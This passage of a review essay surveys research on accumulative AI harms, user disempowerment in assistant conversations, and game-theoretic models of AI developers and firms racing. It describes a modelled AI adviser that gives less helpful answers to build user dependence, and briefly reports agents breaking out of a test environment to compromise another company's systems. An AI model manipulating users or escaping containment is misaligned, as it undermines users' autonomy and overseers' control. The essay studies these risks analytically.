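A matching experiment on AI would need to measure what people would pay to have everyone around them give it up. The amount someone would want for giving up their own assistant cannot reveal a trap, for the same reason that the $55 people wanted for giving up TikTok could not.

*Towards an AI Buddy for every University Student?* (2026) reports a survey in which 58 per cent of students said they would feel compelled to adopt an AI study companion if others were gaining an advantage from one. Only 27 per cent believed that users would have an advantage, and 45 per cent were unsure, so many students would apparently adopt the tool as a precaution. But the situation was hypothetical, with no money at stake, and people can feel compelled to use something without wishing it gone.

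AI might also affect people through their own repeated use of it. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply might be kind, plausible and within the rules, but over many sessions the person finds it harder and harder to consider another explanation. Safety tests that grade one reply at a time would miss this gradual change.

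Social media feeds raise a similar problem, since every post can be acceptable even when the selection is narrow. Li and colleagues suspect that assistants could have a stronger effect. A feed mostly chooses among existing posts, whereas an assistant writes a new answer to the user's latest objection, can infer private facts from ordinary text, and may remember them next time. This is a hypothesis about design, and they say the comparison does not show that repeated AI use is harmful. Even for social media, the effects vary. One study they cite found that use was associated with better moods in some adolescents, worse moods in others, and little or no difference in the rest.

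### Disempowerment in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest body of direct evidence. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, so the company was partly studying its own product.

They define people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Suppose a town wants to clear a forest, and a resident asks an assistant for help with a public comment. The assistant might wrongly describe the forest as scrubland. It might talk the resident into ranking jobs above wildlife. Or it might write a comment that the resident sends without noticing that it conflicts with their values.

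Transcripts seldom reveal what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured whether a conversation could disempower the user. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". An assistant that confirms a user's delusion about a government plot would be an example of severe reality distortion.

About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Severe cases of users handing moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI were rarer, but each type still occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but under 1 per cent of those on software development, the most common use.

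Such low rates are sensitive to the rating model's mistakes. Its ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. If it wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two thirds of the reported figure. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

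The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting supposed conspirators. In 0.018 per cent, users had acted in ways they apparently regretted. Some had sent a message the AI had drafted, then complained that it didn't sound like them. Both figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret taking advice do not always return to the chat to say so.

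The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but the cause is unclear. The researchers measured this in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects cannot explain all of the increase. New Claude models came out around the time of the sharpest rise, but users may also have become more willing to confide in an assistant, or different people may have started leaving ratings. And as models make fewer plain mistakes, users complain about them less, so personal conversations form a larger share of the rated conversations.

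Users gave these conversations more thumbs up than average, except when they had already acted on the advice and regretted it. A company that trained its assistant simply to please users could therefore end up encouraging dependence. However, when the researchers tested one of the scoring models that Anthropic uses in training, it neither strongly favoured nor strongly discouraged disempowering answers.

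### When nobody checks

In this study, losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or act on their values. People who navigate by satellite are no worse off for forgetting how to navigate by the stars. But they do need to be able to tell whether an AI's answer is right, and *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) models how a whole society might lose that ability.

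The model begins with one person who can work with AI in several ways. These range from using each answer as a prompt for their own reasoning, and accepting only what they can justify themselves, to accepting any answer without an obvious mistake. With experience, trust and the effort of checking push people towards accepting answers by default, while visible errors push them back. Because errors can be hard to see in a fluent answer, people who care most about getting a lot done tend to settle into accepting by default.

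Hila then turns to what happens between people. Someone who accepts answers unchecked gets more done than a careful colleague, so careful workers fall behind unless they do the same. Yet everyone would be better off if everyone checked. As adoption spreads, unchecked errors enter the material that other people use, while the ability to spot them declines. Hila expresses a user's payoff as

*payoff = P(n)/C + r·n*

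where *n* is the number of people who delegate without checking, *P(n)* is the quality of the results, *C* is the effort they take, and *r* is the small benefit of working in the same way as each other person. Beyond some threshold, *P(n)* falls as *n* grows.

The paper has no data, but an example with invented numbers can illustrate the trap. There are 100 workers. A checked task takes one hour and is right 95 per cent of the time. An unchecked task takes half an hour and is right 90 per cent of the time as long as no more than 40 people skip checking. Each person beyond 40 lowers that accuracy by one percentage point. The value of *r* is 0.004, and workers who check have the same kind of payoff as those who don't.

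| Workers who don't check | Unchecked work that is right | Payoff without checking | Payoff with checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 1.35 |
| 1 | 90% | 1.80 | 1.35 |
| 40 | 90% | 1.96 | 1.19 |
| 70 | 60% | 1.48 | 1.07 |
| 99 | 31% | 1.02 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 30% | 1.00 | – |

The first person to stop checking gains a third. Once 79 people have stopped, even those who stopped are worse off than when everyone checked, but nobody can do better by going back alone. If everyone went back together, each person would rise from 1.00 to 1.35, provided that people still knew how to check. If lack of practice had doubled the time a checked task takes, going back together would yield only about 0.88 each, so it would no longer be worthwhile. The lost skill would then keep people from going back, as switching costs do in other cases of lock-in.

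All of this assumes that quality falls as use spreads, but quality may not fall. Better models make fewer errors, and one AI system can check another's work. If unchecked work in the example stayed 90 per cent right at every level of use, everyone would be better off delegating and there would be no trap. The model is most plausible where errors are hard to see and feed into later work, as in Pilditch's account of officials who rely on AI advice because they cannot judge it. Hila also describes two less gloomy possibilities, in which enough users remain careful to keep standards up, or institutions require people to show where their results come from.

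### An adviser that gains from reliance

In Hila's model, people drift into dependence because it saves effort. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, asks when an AI would have a reason to encourage this dependence. He considers a system that can only give advice. Such a system seems safe only as long as people can ignore its advice, and they may do so less over time. A driver who at first checks an assistant's directions may, a year later, follow every turn and be unable to find the way alone.

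Oberman calls the share of behaviour that follows the advice ε. After each message it changes according to

*new ε = (1 − δ)·ε + η·(1 − ε)*

where η is how strongly the message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. The AI earns approval from the user, and users who already rely on it approve more readily. In each round it can either give its most helpful answer or give a slightly less helpful one that builds reliance. The second choice costs some approval now and brings in a little more in every later round.

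In his example, a reliance-building message lowers approval by 0.1 units and raises ε from 0 to 0.01, which adds 0.01 units to each later round. Reliance does not fade, and the AI values each round 5 per cent less than the one before. In a session of 15 rounds, building reliance at the start gains about 0.097 units, slightly less than the 0.1 lost. With 16 rounds, it gains about 0.102. One extra round therefore changes the best strategy from helping to building dependence, although the AI and its reward are the same. Longer memory and longer relationships can make an assistant more useful, and in this model they also make manipulation the better strategy.

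A safety test at launch cannot catch this, because no single message has much effect and the harm comes from later growth in ε. Limiting how much of someone's behaviour may follow the AI's advice would protect their remaining control. Wiping the AI's influence after short sessions would remove the reason to build dependence. Neither measure would reverse decisions people have already made on its advice or restore skills they have lost.

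The ratings in *Who's in Charge?* fit Oberman's assumption that reliance can win approval. They do not show that Claude plans for reliance, and the scoring model's nearly neutral scores are some evidence against a strong push toward it. It is also debatable whether an assistant like Oberman's would be misaligned. It would be if its developer wanted an honest adviser, but if the developer wanted satisfied customers who keep coming back, the assistant would be working as intended and the failure would lie in the business model.

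### From many small harms to a catastrophe

None of this evidence establishes a route to existential catastrophe. A student who would pay $24 for a month without TikTok is somewhat less content but can still vote, study and complain. At 100 million conversations a day, the rate Sharma and colleagues found would mean about 76,000 daily conversations with severe potential to distort users' view of reality. That would be a serious public health problem, but a country can have such a problem and still be able to deal with it.

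The harm would have to damage that ability. Even many separate mistakes about partners and neighbours need not push society in any particular direction, but the same mistake might if many ministries and newsrooms made it because they all consulted the same model. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes such links between small harms and failing institutions in her work on accumulative existential risk. Sharma and colleagues suggest that competition could be another link. People who work with AI may outperform people who work without it, even if the AI has distorted their judgement, and important work would then drift away from what humans value. They argue for this effect but did not measure it. Li and colleagues want cumulative harm to receive sustained attention alongside existential threats, but they do not claim that it is equally severe.

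Many of the students knew they were trapped on social media and told researchers so. This is somewhat reassuring, because people who know they are trapped can support a tax or a ban. Most of the Claude users who had come to believe something false, however, kept believing it, and they rated those conversations better than average. If reliance on AI did create a similar trap, many people in it might see no reason to leave.

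## Competition between AI developers over speed and safety

Hardly any of the millions of people who use TikTok or AI assistants could change the overall result alone, but frontier models come from a handful of companies whose leaders know about the danger. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, yet all three companies have kept building more capable systems. Economists and philosophers have tried to explain this with models of a race in which a developer can get ahead by taking less care.

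### How a race lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work starts from. In this model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c − s*, wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

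A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, *µ*, determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When *µ* is large, a team gains little by cutting safety.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All of them then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*µ*. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s·e*, so the cut gains it ε·*s·e*/*µ*. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and its AI is now more dangerous, which costs ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

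*s·e/µ = 1/n*, so *s = µ/(e·n)*

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. A team with more rivals is less likely to win, so it worries less about the safety of its own AI, while cutting safety still helps its chances as much as before. More enmity makes losing worse, so cutting safety becomes more attractive.

If each team knows only its own capability *x*, the same reasoning gives *s = x/(e·n − e + 1)*, so weaker teams take fewer precautions. If everyone's capability is public, the outcome depends on Δ, the leader's advantage over the second team. The second team can overtake only by setting its safety level lower than the leader's by Δ. Its payoff would then be *s* − Δ, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it lets the leader win. The leader therefore chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, because this is the safest level that gives the second team no reason to overtake.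 With an advantage of 0.3 and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 70 per cent.

These formulas give the following chances of disaster when *µ* is 1.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

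The risk of disaster is lowest in every case compared when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', a result that surprised the researchers. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has an added reason to cut safety. Extra teams nearly always increase the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. At *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams but about 1 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others.

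Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge, although mergers would also concentrate power. In their model, each team chooses a safety level once and cannot react to what the others do. Some later models reach different conclusions by changing this assumption.

### Whether a worse disaster deters anyone

It seems natural that developers would hold back if the possible disaster were bad enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper that first appeared in December 2025, argues that they would not. Two players decide when to deploy a very powerful AI. The first to deploy becomes the leader, and their payoffs are

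*leader: (1 − S)·π·V − (1 − π)·D − I*

*follower: S·π·V − (1 − π)·D*

where *V* is the value of the AI, *π* the chance that it is safe, *D* the cost of a disaster to each player, *I* the cost of deployment and *S* the follower's share of the prize. The disaster costs both players the same, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following.

Suppose *π* is 80 per cent, *D* is 100, *I* is 10 and the follower gets nothing. Leading is better than following if the AI is worth more than 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the AI is worth more than 37.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If the AI is worth 20, the leader expects to lose 14 and the follower 20, so each would rather lead. A worse disaster widens the range in which players deploy at an expected loss. If *D* rises to 1,000, the lower limit stays at 12.5 but the upper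 limit rises to 262.5.

Players who think they are more careful than their rivals deploy even sooner. If a player in this example believes that the rival's AI has only a 70 per cent chance of being safe, going first prevents an expected loss of 10. That cancels the whole loss from deploying, so the lower limit falls from 12.5 to zero. This reason to go first becomes stronger the more the player fears a disaster. Tan finds the same reasoning in public statements by the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

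Sharing the prize would help. In the example, the suicide region disappears once the follower gets 40 per cent of the prize. Tan also proposes making developers privately liable for unsafe deployment, at up to twice the cost of the disaster. Nobody could collect damages after an extinction, so liability would have to work by deterring developers beforehand.

The result depends heavily on Tan's assumption that if one player waits, the rival deploys at once, with an AI that is just as dangerous. If both waited, neither would lose anything, and each would have more time for safety research. Tan accepts that the model describes a race already under way, and cites Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who found that cooperation before a race begins can be stable if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first.

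*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger until the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. From then on, a disaster could end both firms' profits, and a wider gap between that firm and safety research never reduces the danger and may increase it.

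Suppose two equally advanced firms would each increase their profits by 10 per cent a year if both raced. If safety research moved at half their top speed, they could slow down to match it, or "pace", and their profits would grow by 5 per cent a year without any danger. Both would prefer pacing if racing carried a constant risk of disaster above 5 per cent a year. Either might still be tempted to race alone, since that would also take profit from its rival. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable when the danger is low. At intermediate levels, racing and pacing are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. When the danger is high, only pacing is stable, and the firm in front pauses until safety research or its rival has caught up.

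The two models lead to different conclusions because waiting has a different effect in each. In Tan's model, a player who waits cannot prevent the disaster, while in Fudenberg and Koh's, a leader that pauses reduces the danger for everyone. The models also have different implications for the warning shots that Carlsmith expects. Tan thinks smaller disasters would not slow the race, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model, an accident that convinced both firms the danger was high could move them from racing to pacing.

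Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain if firms can temporarily hide their newest capabilities, because a cheater can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Transparency therefore helps in their model, although information was harmful in Armstrong's. Real developers make new decisions every few months and watch each other closely, so the newer result is probably the better guide, at least for a two-developer race.

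### What the incentive to race consists of

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much faster competing developers go than they would under a common rule. In the model, three laboratories choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The race runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Both figures are judgements taken from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

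A laboratory will accept another month of delay only if the month removes enough danger. Gan calls the required reduction a hurdle:

*hurdle = N·r + κ·(N − 1)·w*

Here *N* is the number of laboratories and *r* is the monthly discount rate, 0.25 per cent. The parameter *κ* measures how much an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning. It is set at 0.075, so a year's head start multiplies the odds by about 2.5. The prize is a share *w*, set at one half, of what the laboratories stand to gain.

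A laboratory will accept delay only if each month reduces the total hazard by about 8.3 percentage points. Of this, 0.25 points come from impatience, 0.5 from an externality (each laboratory counts only a third of the danger it adds), and 7.5 from competition for the prize. Under a rule binding all three laboratories, a reduction of 0.25 points per month would be enough to justify the delay.

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
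|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and a common rule, but removing it after the externality closes only 39 per cent, because the two forces strengthen each other. These two figures average 65 per cent. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the average falls to 44 per cent and the externality matters slightly more than the contest.

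These sizes depend on how Gan set up the calculation. He assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, then made the contest strong enough to produce that result, so the contest's large share partly reflects that assumption. The laboratories in the model also earn nothing from customers during the contest. No government is likely to hold capability research near zero for almost six years. The 12-month rule is closer to something a government might try, but it still leaves a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe in the model.

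In Gan's main case, the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent when two laboratories race and 81 per cent when four do. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that splitting an industry among more firms raises the danger. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and a larger share of the industry's total goes to speed when there are more competitors. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect to be worse off for it. Giving each firm more resources always brings powerful AI sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the danger depends on whether the market is above or below that size. They therefore expect remedies such as mergers, limits on resources or a cautious public developer to help only in some markets.

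Gan also considers an unusual remedy, in which every laboratory publishes its findings immediately. No laboratory could then get ahead, and in the model all would slow to the pace that a common rule would set. In practice, however, publications come late and are incomplete, and they would also help foreign rivals.

### If the AI is the winner

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, begins with students asking why anyone is still building AI. The usual answer is that AI is an arms race. *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023), by Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, rejects that comparison. The side that gets ahead in an ordinary arms race can win, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, in which case hurrying helps developers lose. Grace compares developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by walking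 carefully, but someone starts to sprint, thinking that a neighbour might do it first and less carefully. The same reasoning lowers the limit for deployment in Tan's model.

An example with invented numbers shows when the objection holds. Two developers can each race or hold back. A sole winner gets 100, a tie gives each 50, and a disaster leaves both with nothing. If both hold back, they have a 95 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, so each expects 47.5.

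| Chance of avoiding disaster if one races / both race | Value of second place | Best reply to a rival who holds back | Best reply to a rival who races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 60% | 30 | Race (80 against 47.5) | Race (30 against 24) |
| 40% / 20% | 0 | Hold back (47.5 against 40) | Race (10 against 0) |
| 40% / 20% | 30 | Hold back (47.5 against 40) | Hold back (12 against 10) |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does, but if both race they end up with less than if both had held back. The middle row has two stable outcomes, both racing or both holding back, because each developer wants to do what the other does. In the last row Grace is right, and a developer who understands the danger has no reason to race. The danger is the same in the last two rows, so the difference comes from how bad it is to finish second, which is what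 Armstrong's enmity measures.

However, Grace's point does not show that developers will stop. In Armstrong's model, as skill comes to count for almost nothing, teams end up taking no precautions and nobody gains, even though each cut in safety was worthwhile given what the others were doing. The point better supports the idea that an agreement could hold, since in the last two rows nobody would gain by breaking one. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) likewise says that AI development is a classic trap only under certain payoffs, and that the conditions for an agreement are worse than they were for successful arms control treaties on most of the eight points it compares.

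### People and language models in the same race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 340 volunteers recruited online completed a simple race in pairs, each playing the role of a company. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them 1 step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared them.

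| Your choice | Points if the rival plays safe | Points if the rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe.

Suppose the maximum chance of a setback is 60 per cent, both players have played safe for four rounds, and each has 4 points and 4 steps. The race happens to end after the fifth round. If both play safe again, each gets 1 more point and half the prize, for a total of 55. If only one plays unsafe, that player wins with 4 + 2.4 + 100 = 106.4 points, and the safe player is left with 4.6. One unsafe round in five gives a 12 per cent chance of a setback, so the unsafe player's expected total is about 93.6. If both play unsafe, each expects about 49.3. Playing unsafe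 is therefore the dominant strategy in that round, even though both players would do better if both played safe.

For the whole race, though, the best policy depends on what the other player does, as in the middle row of the earlier example. In a race of average length, nine rounds, a player whose rival always plays safe can expect 59 points from always playing safe and 48.6 from always playing unsafe. If the rival always plays unsafe, the player can expect 5.4 points from always playing safe and 27.2 from always playing unsafe.

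Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. They expected fewer unsafe choices when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but people made unsafe choices about 56 per cent of the time in both groups. They also expected a person's willingness to gamble in a separate task to predict unsafe choices, but it did not. After seeing early results, the researchers added a group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, which made unsafe choices 64 per cent of the time.

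The paper's main findings come from exploratory analyses made after those predictions had failed. In the clearest result, the odds of a player making an unsafe choice were more than twice as high if the rival had just made one, though Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading this as cause and effect. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Among pairs who had both just played safe, the player ahead was less likely to switch to unsafe play, but this was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the full analysis, and a simpler analysis showed a slight difference in the opposite direction.

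In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same race against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, the rate of unsafe play was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5, 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano and 73 to 83 per cent for three Gemini models, compared with 56 per cent for humans. Individual people varied far more than separate runs of most models did. Describing the company's executive as fond of risk instead of cautious raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models tested for this effect.

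All of these results are exploratory too, and it is unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested this thoroughly only for an eighth, smaller model, which recalled the rules almost perfectly but worked out the new state of the race correctly just 22 per cent of the time. Two of the models also played with three, four and five competitors, and neither became steadily less safe as the group grew. But the payoffs changed with the number of players, so this is weak evidence against the prediction that more competitors mean more danger.

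Neither experiment can settle Tan's dispute with Fudenberg and Koh, because a setback in this game hurts only the winner, while their models concern a disaster that harms everyone.

### A delay and an accord

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the American government to back an international effort to make a slowdown possible. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies' profits.

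In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had unilaterally postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision, and smaller-scale research continued. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project gave a median forecast that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days.

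In Gan's model, slowing down is also much less effective when one laboratory does it alone. If one of three laboratories cuts its capability research almost to nothing, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That reduction is about a quarter of what the same rule would achieve if it bound all three. Halving capability research at all three lengthens an 18-month race to only about 22 months, because their computing power keeps growing.

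Still, the figure of two to three days counts only lost speed, not whatever Anthropic learns about security and alignment in those six weeks or any effect on its rivals' willingness to pause too. A voluntary pause by a leading developer fits Fudenberg and Koh's model better than Tan's, but a delay this short sets Anthropic back too little to be much of a test. The evidence for pacing would be much stronger if other developers matched the pause, or if Anthropic kept waiting while a rival overtook it.

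The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026, covers more of the industry but does not address the speed of development. Each company promises internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the results. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the companies must set up the teams and hire the auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, though its text allows for later legislation.

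Gan expects the accord not to slow the race, because each company would still gain as much by speeding up. The accord could still lower the danger if audits led companies to put more into safety. When he raises safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of computing power at every laboratory in his model, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 54 per cent, even though the laboratories respond by racing faster. This is a larger reduction than one laboratory achieves by almost stopping. But the accord does not set a share for safety research, and his model cannot be used to predict whether audits would lead companies to raise theirs to that level.

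### Drifting into risk

Everyone in these models knows the odds and chooses to accept them, but *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* describes a drift into risk that requires no such choice. The idea comes from Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had seen erosion in the seals of the booster rockets for years, but every flight that returned safely made the damage seem more acceptable. The launch schedule was already late, and by the night before the last flight, engineers who wanted to wait had to prove that launching was unsafe, when others should have had to prove it was safe.

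The paper identifies four causes, including pressure to produce and false comfort from past success. The third is that warnings get lost between departments. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators had grown used to handling small faults informally, and important information never reached the people who could have acted on it. The fourth is weakening oversight. Boeing employees carried out much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX on behalf of the regulator. When the regulator's engineers objected, their managers overruled them.

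The paper finds four problems at AI companies. Competition pushes them to release models quickly, and each release without a disaster makes stricter tests harder to justify. Safety teams often cannot stop a launch, and companies write and enforce most of their own safety policies. The paper also cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and compromised another company's systems.

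A comparison of three disasters cannot show how often such drift leads to disaster, because it leaves out organisations that drifted without an accident or corrected themselves in time. AI companies also discuss the dangers of their work far more openly than NASA or Boeing did. According to the paper, changes in AI companies' safety policies might reflect learning as easily as drift.

If drift is a large part of the problem, the accord may do more good than Gan's model suggests, since outside auditors and board committees could notice risks that staff have stopped seeing. But the paper calls for evaluators who are not funded by the companies they examine, and under the accord each company hires its own auditor. The paper also suggests checking whether companies change their safety policies when new safety findings appear, which would point to learning, or loosen them when a rival releases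 a model, which would point to drift.

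## Firms that replace workers faster than is good for all of them

Companies that buy AI may also be caught in a race. Each can cut costs by replacing staff, but the staff of all companies are also their customers. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 employees, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion about AI within a year. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026), competing companies do not hold back even when they can all see that layoffs are destroying their own sales.

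### Ten firms and one task

The model has several identical firms that sell the same product and split total sales equally. Each firm simultaneously decides what share of its jobs to hand to AI. Workers spend part of their wages on the product, while owners spend none of their profits on it. Workers who lose their jobs recover only some of their pay, through new work or benefits.

Suppose there are ten firms, and a task costs 50 when a person does it and 45 when AI does it. A firm that automates the task saves 5. The worker loses 50 in wages and recovers 10. The worker would have spent half of the remaining 40 on the firms' product, so sales fall by 20, and each firm loses a tenth of that, or 2. The firm that automated gains 3 overall, the other nine lose 18 between them, and all ten together lose 15.

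A firm gains 3 by automating such a task whatever the other firms do, so automation is a dominant strategy. If every firm automates one, each saves 5, loses 20 in sales and ends up 15 worse off. A firm that refused while the other nine automated would be 18 worse off. The externality falls on rival firms as well as on workers, so even owners who care only about profit would prefer less automation.

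| Number of firms | Sales the automating firm loses | Its own gain | Result for all firms together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | −15 | −15 |
| 2 | 10 | −5 | −15 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | −15 |
| 10 | 2 | 3 | −15 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 4.8 | −15 |

A monopolist would leave this task to the worker, because it would bear the whole loss of sales. With more than four firms, automating is profitable, and it becomes more profitable as the market fragments. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore expect the most excessive automation in industries with many small competitors, not among dominant technology companies. But a monopolist in one industry would still ignore the other 20 that the worker no longer spends in other industries.

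### Harder tasks and cheaper AI

Some tasks are harder to automate than others. Suppose the cost of fitting AI to a task rises steadily from nothing for the easiest to *k* for the hardest. If *s* is the saving per task, *ℓ* the sales destroyed and *N* the number of firms, then

*share of tasks each firm automates = (s − ℓ/N)/k*

*share that would be best for all firms = (s − ℓ)/k*

with both shares kept between 0 and 1. Suppose AI now does a task for 20 instead of 45, so the saving is 30, and *k* is 40. Each of the ten firms automates 70 per cent of its tasks, although 25 per cent would be best for them all. Averaged over all its tasks, a firm ends up 2.8 worse off per task than with no automation, when it could have been 1.25 better off.

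However, if even the hardest task cost less than 10 to convert, full automation would be best for the firms as a group, so they would no longer be in a trap. Each displaced worker would still be 40 poorer. The result would resemble the tomato harvest in California, where the large growers gained and the pickers lost.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also find that excess automation gets worse when AI produces more per task than a person does. Each firm automates partly to take customers from its rivals, and those gains cancel out when all firms do it. This result, too, applies only while some tasks remain too costly to automate.

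### Five remedies that fall short and one that works

The paper tests six policies. In the original ten-firm example, where AI costs 45, they have the following effects.

| Policy | Effect on the firm's gain of 3 | Does it remove the excess? |
|---|---|---|
| A basic income for everyone | None, since it raises sales whether or not the firm automates | No |
| A 30 per cent tax on profits | Falls to 2.1 | No |
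| Retraining that lifts recovered pay from 20 to 60 per cent | Rises to 4, but the firms' joint loss falls from 15 to 5 | Partly |
| Giving workers all the profits | Shrinks but stays positive | Partly |
| A pact among the firms | A member that breaks it still gains 3 | No |
| A tax of 18 on each automated task | Becomes a loss of 15 | Yes |

Firms would not share profits voluntarily either. In this example, a firm that gives its workers an extra dollar gets only 5 cents back in sales, because the workers spend 50 cents on the product and 45 of those cents go to rivals.

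Any tax above 3 would deter a firm from automating this task. The figure of 18, which equals the sales that rivals lose when a firm automates, matters for other tasks. With a tax of 4, a firm would still automate a task that saves it 10, even though the firms together would lose 10. A tax of 18 would prevent that but still allow a firm to automate a task that saves 25, which would leave the firms jointly 5 better off. The government would have to measure how much each firm automates, and firms might move the work abroad. The revenue could pay for retraining, which would reduce the tax needed later. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how taxes on AI could also pay for the regulators who enforce other rules, even if the tax rate doesn't match the harm.

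The case against pacts is less convincing, because Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let firms choose only once. Dasdan gives a condition under which restraint can last when the same firms face the choice repeatedly. Suppose the gains and losses in the example recur every year, and all ten firms hold back until one automates and the other nine follow the next year. The first to break the pact gains 3 for one year and then loses 15 a year. Breaking the pact is worthwhile only if the firm values next year's money at less than a sixth of this year's.

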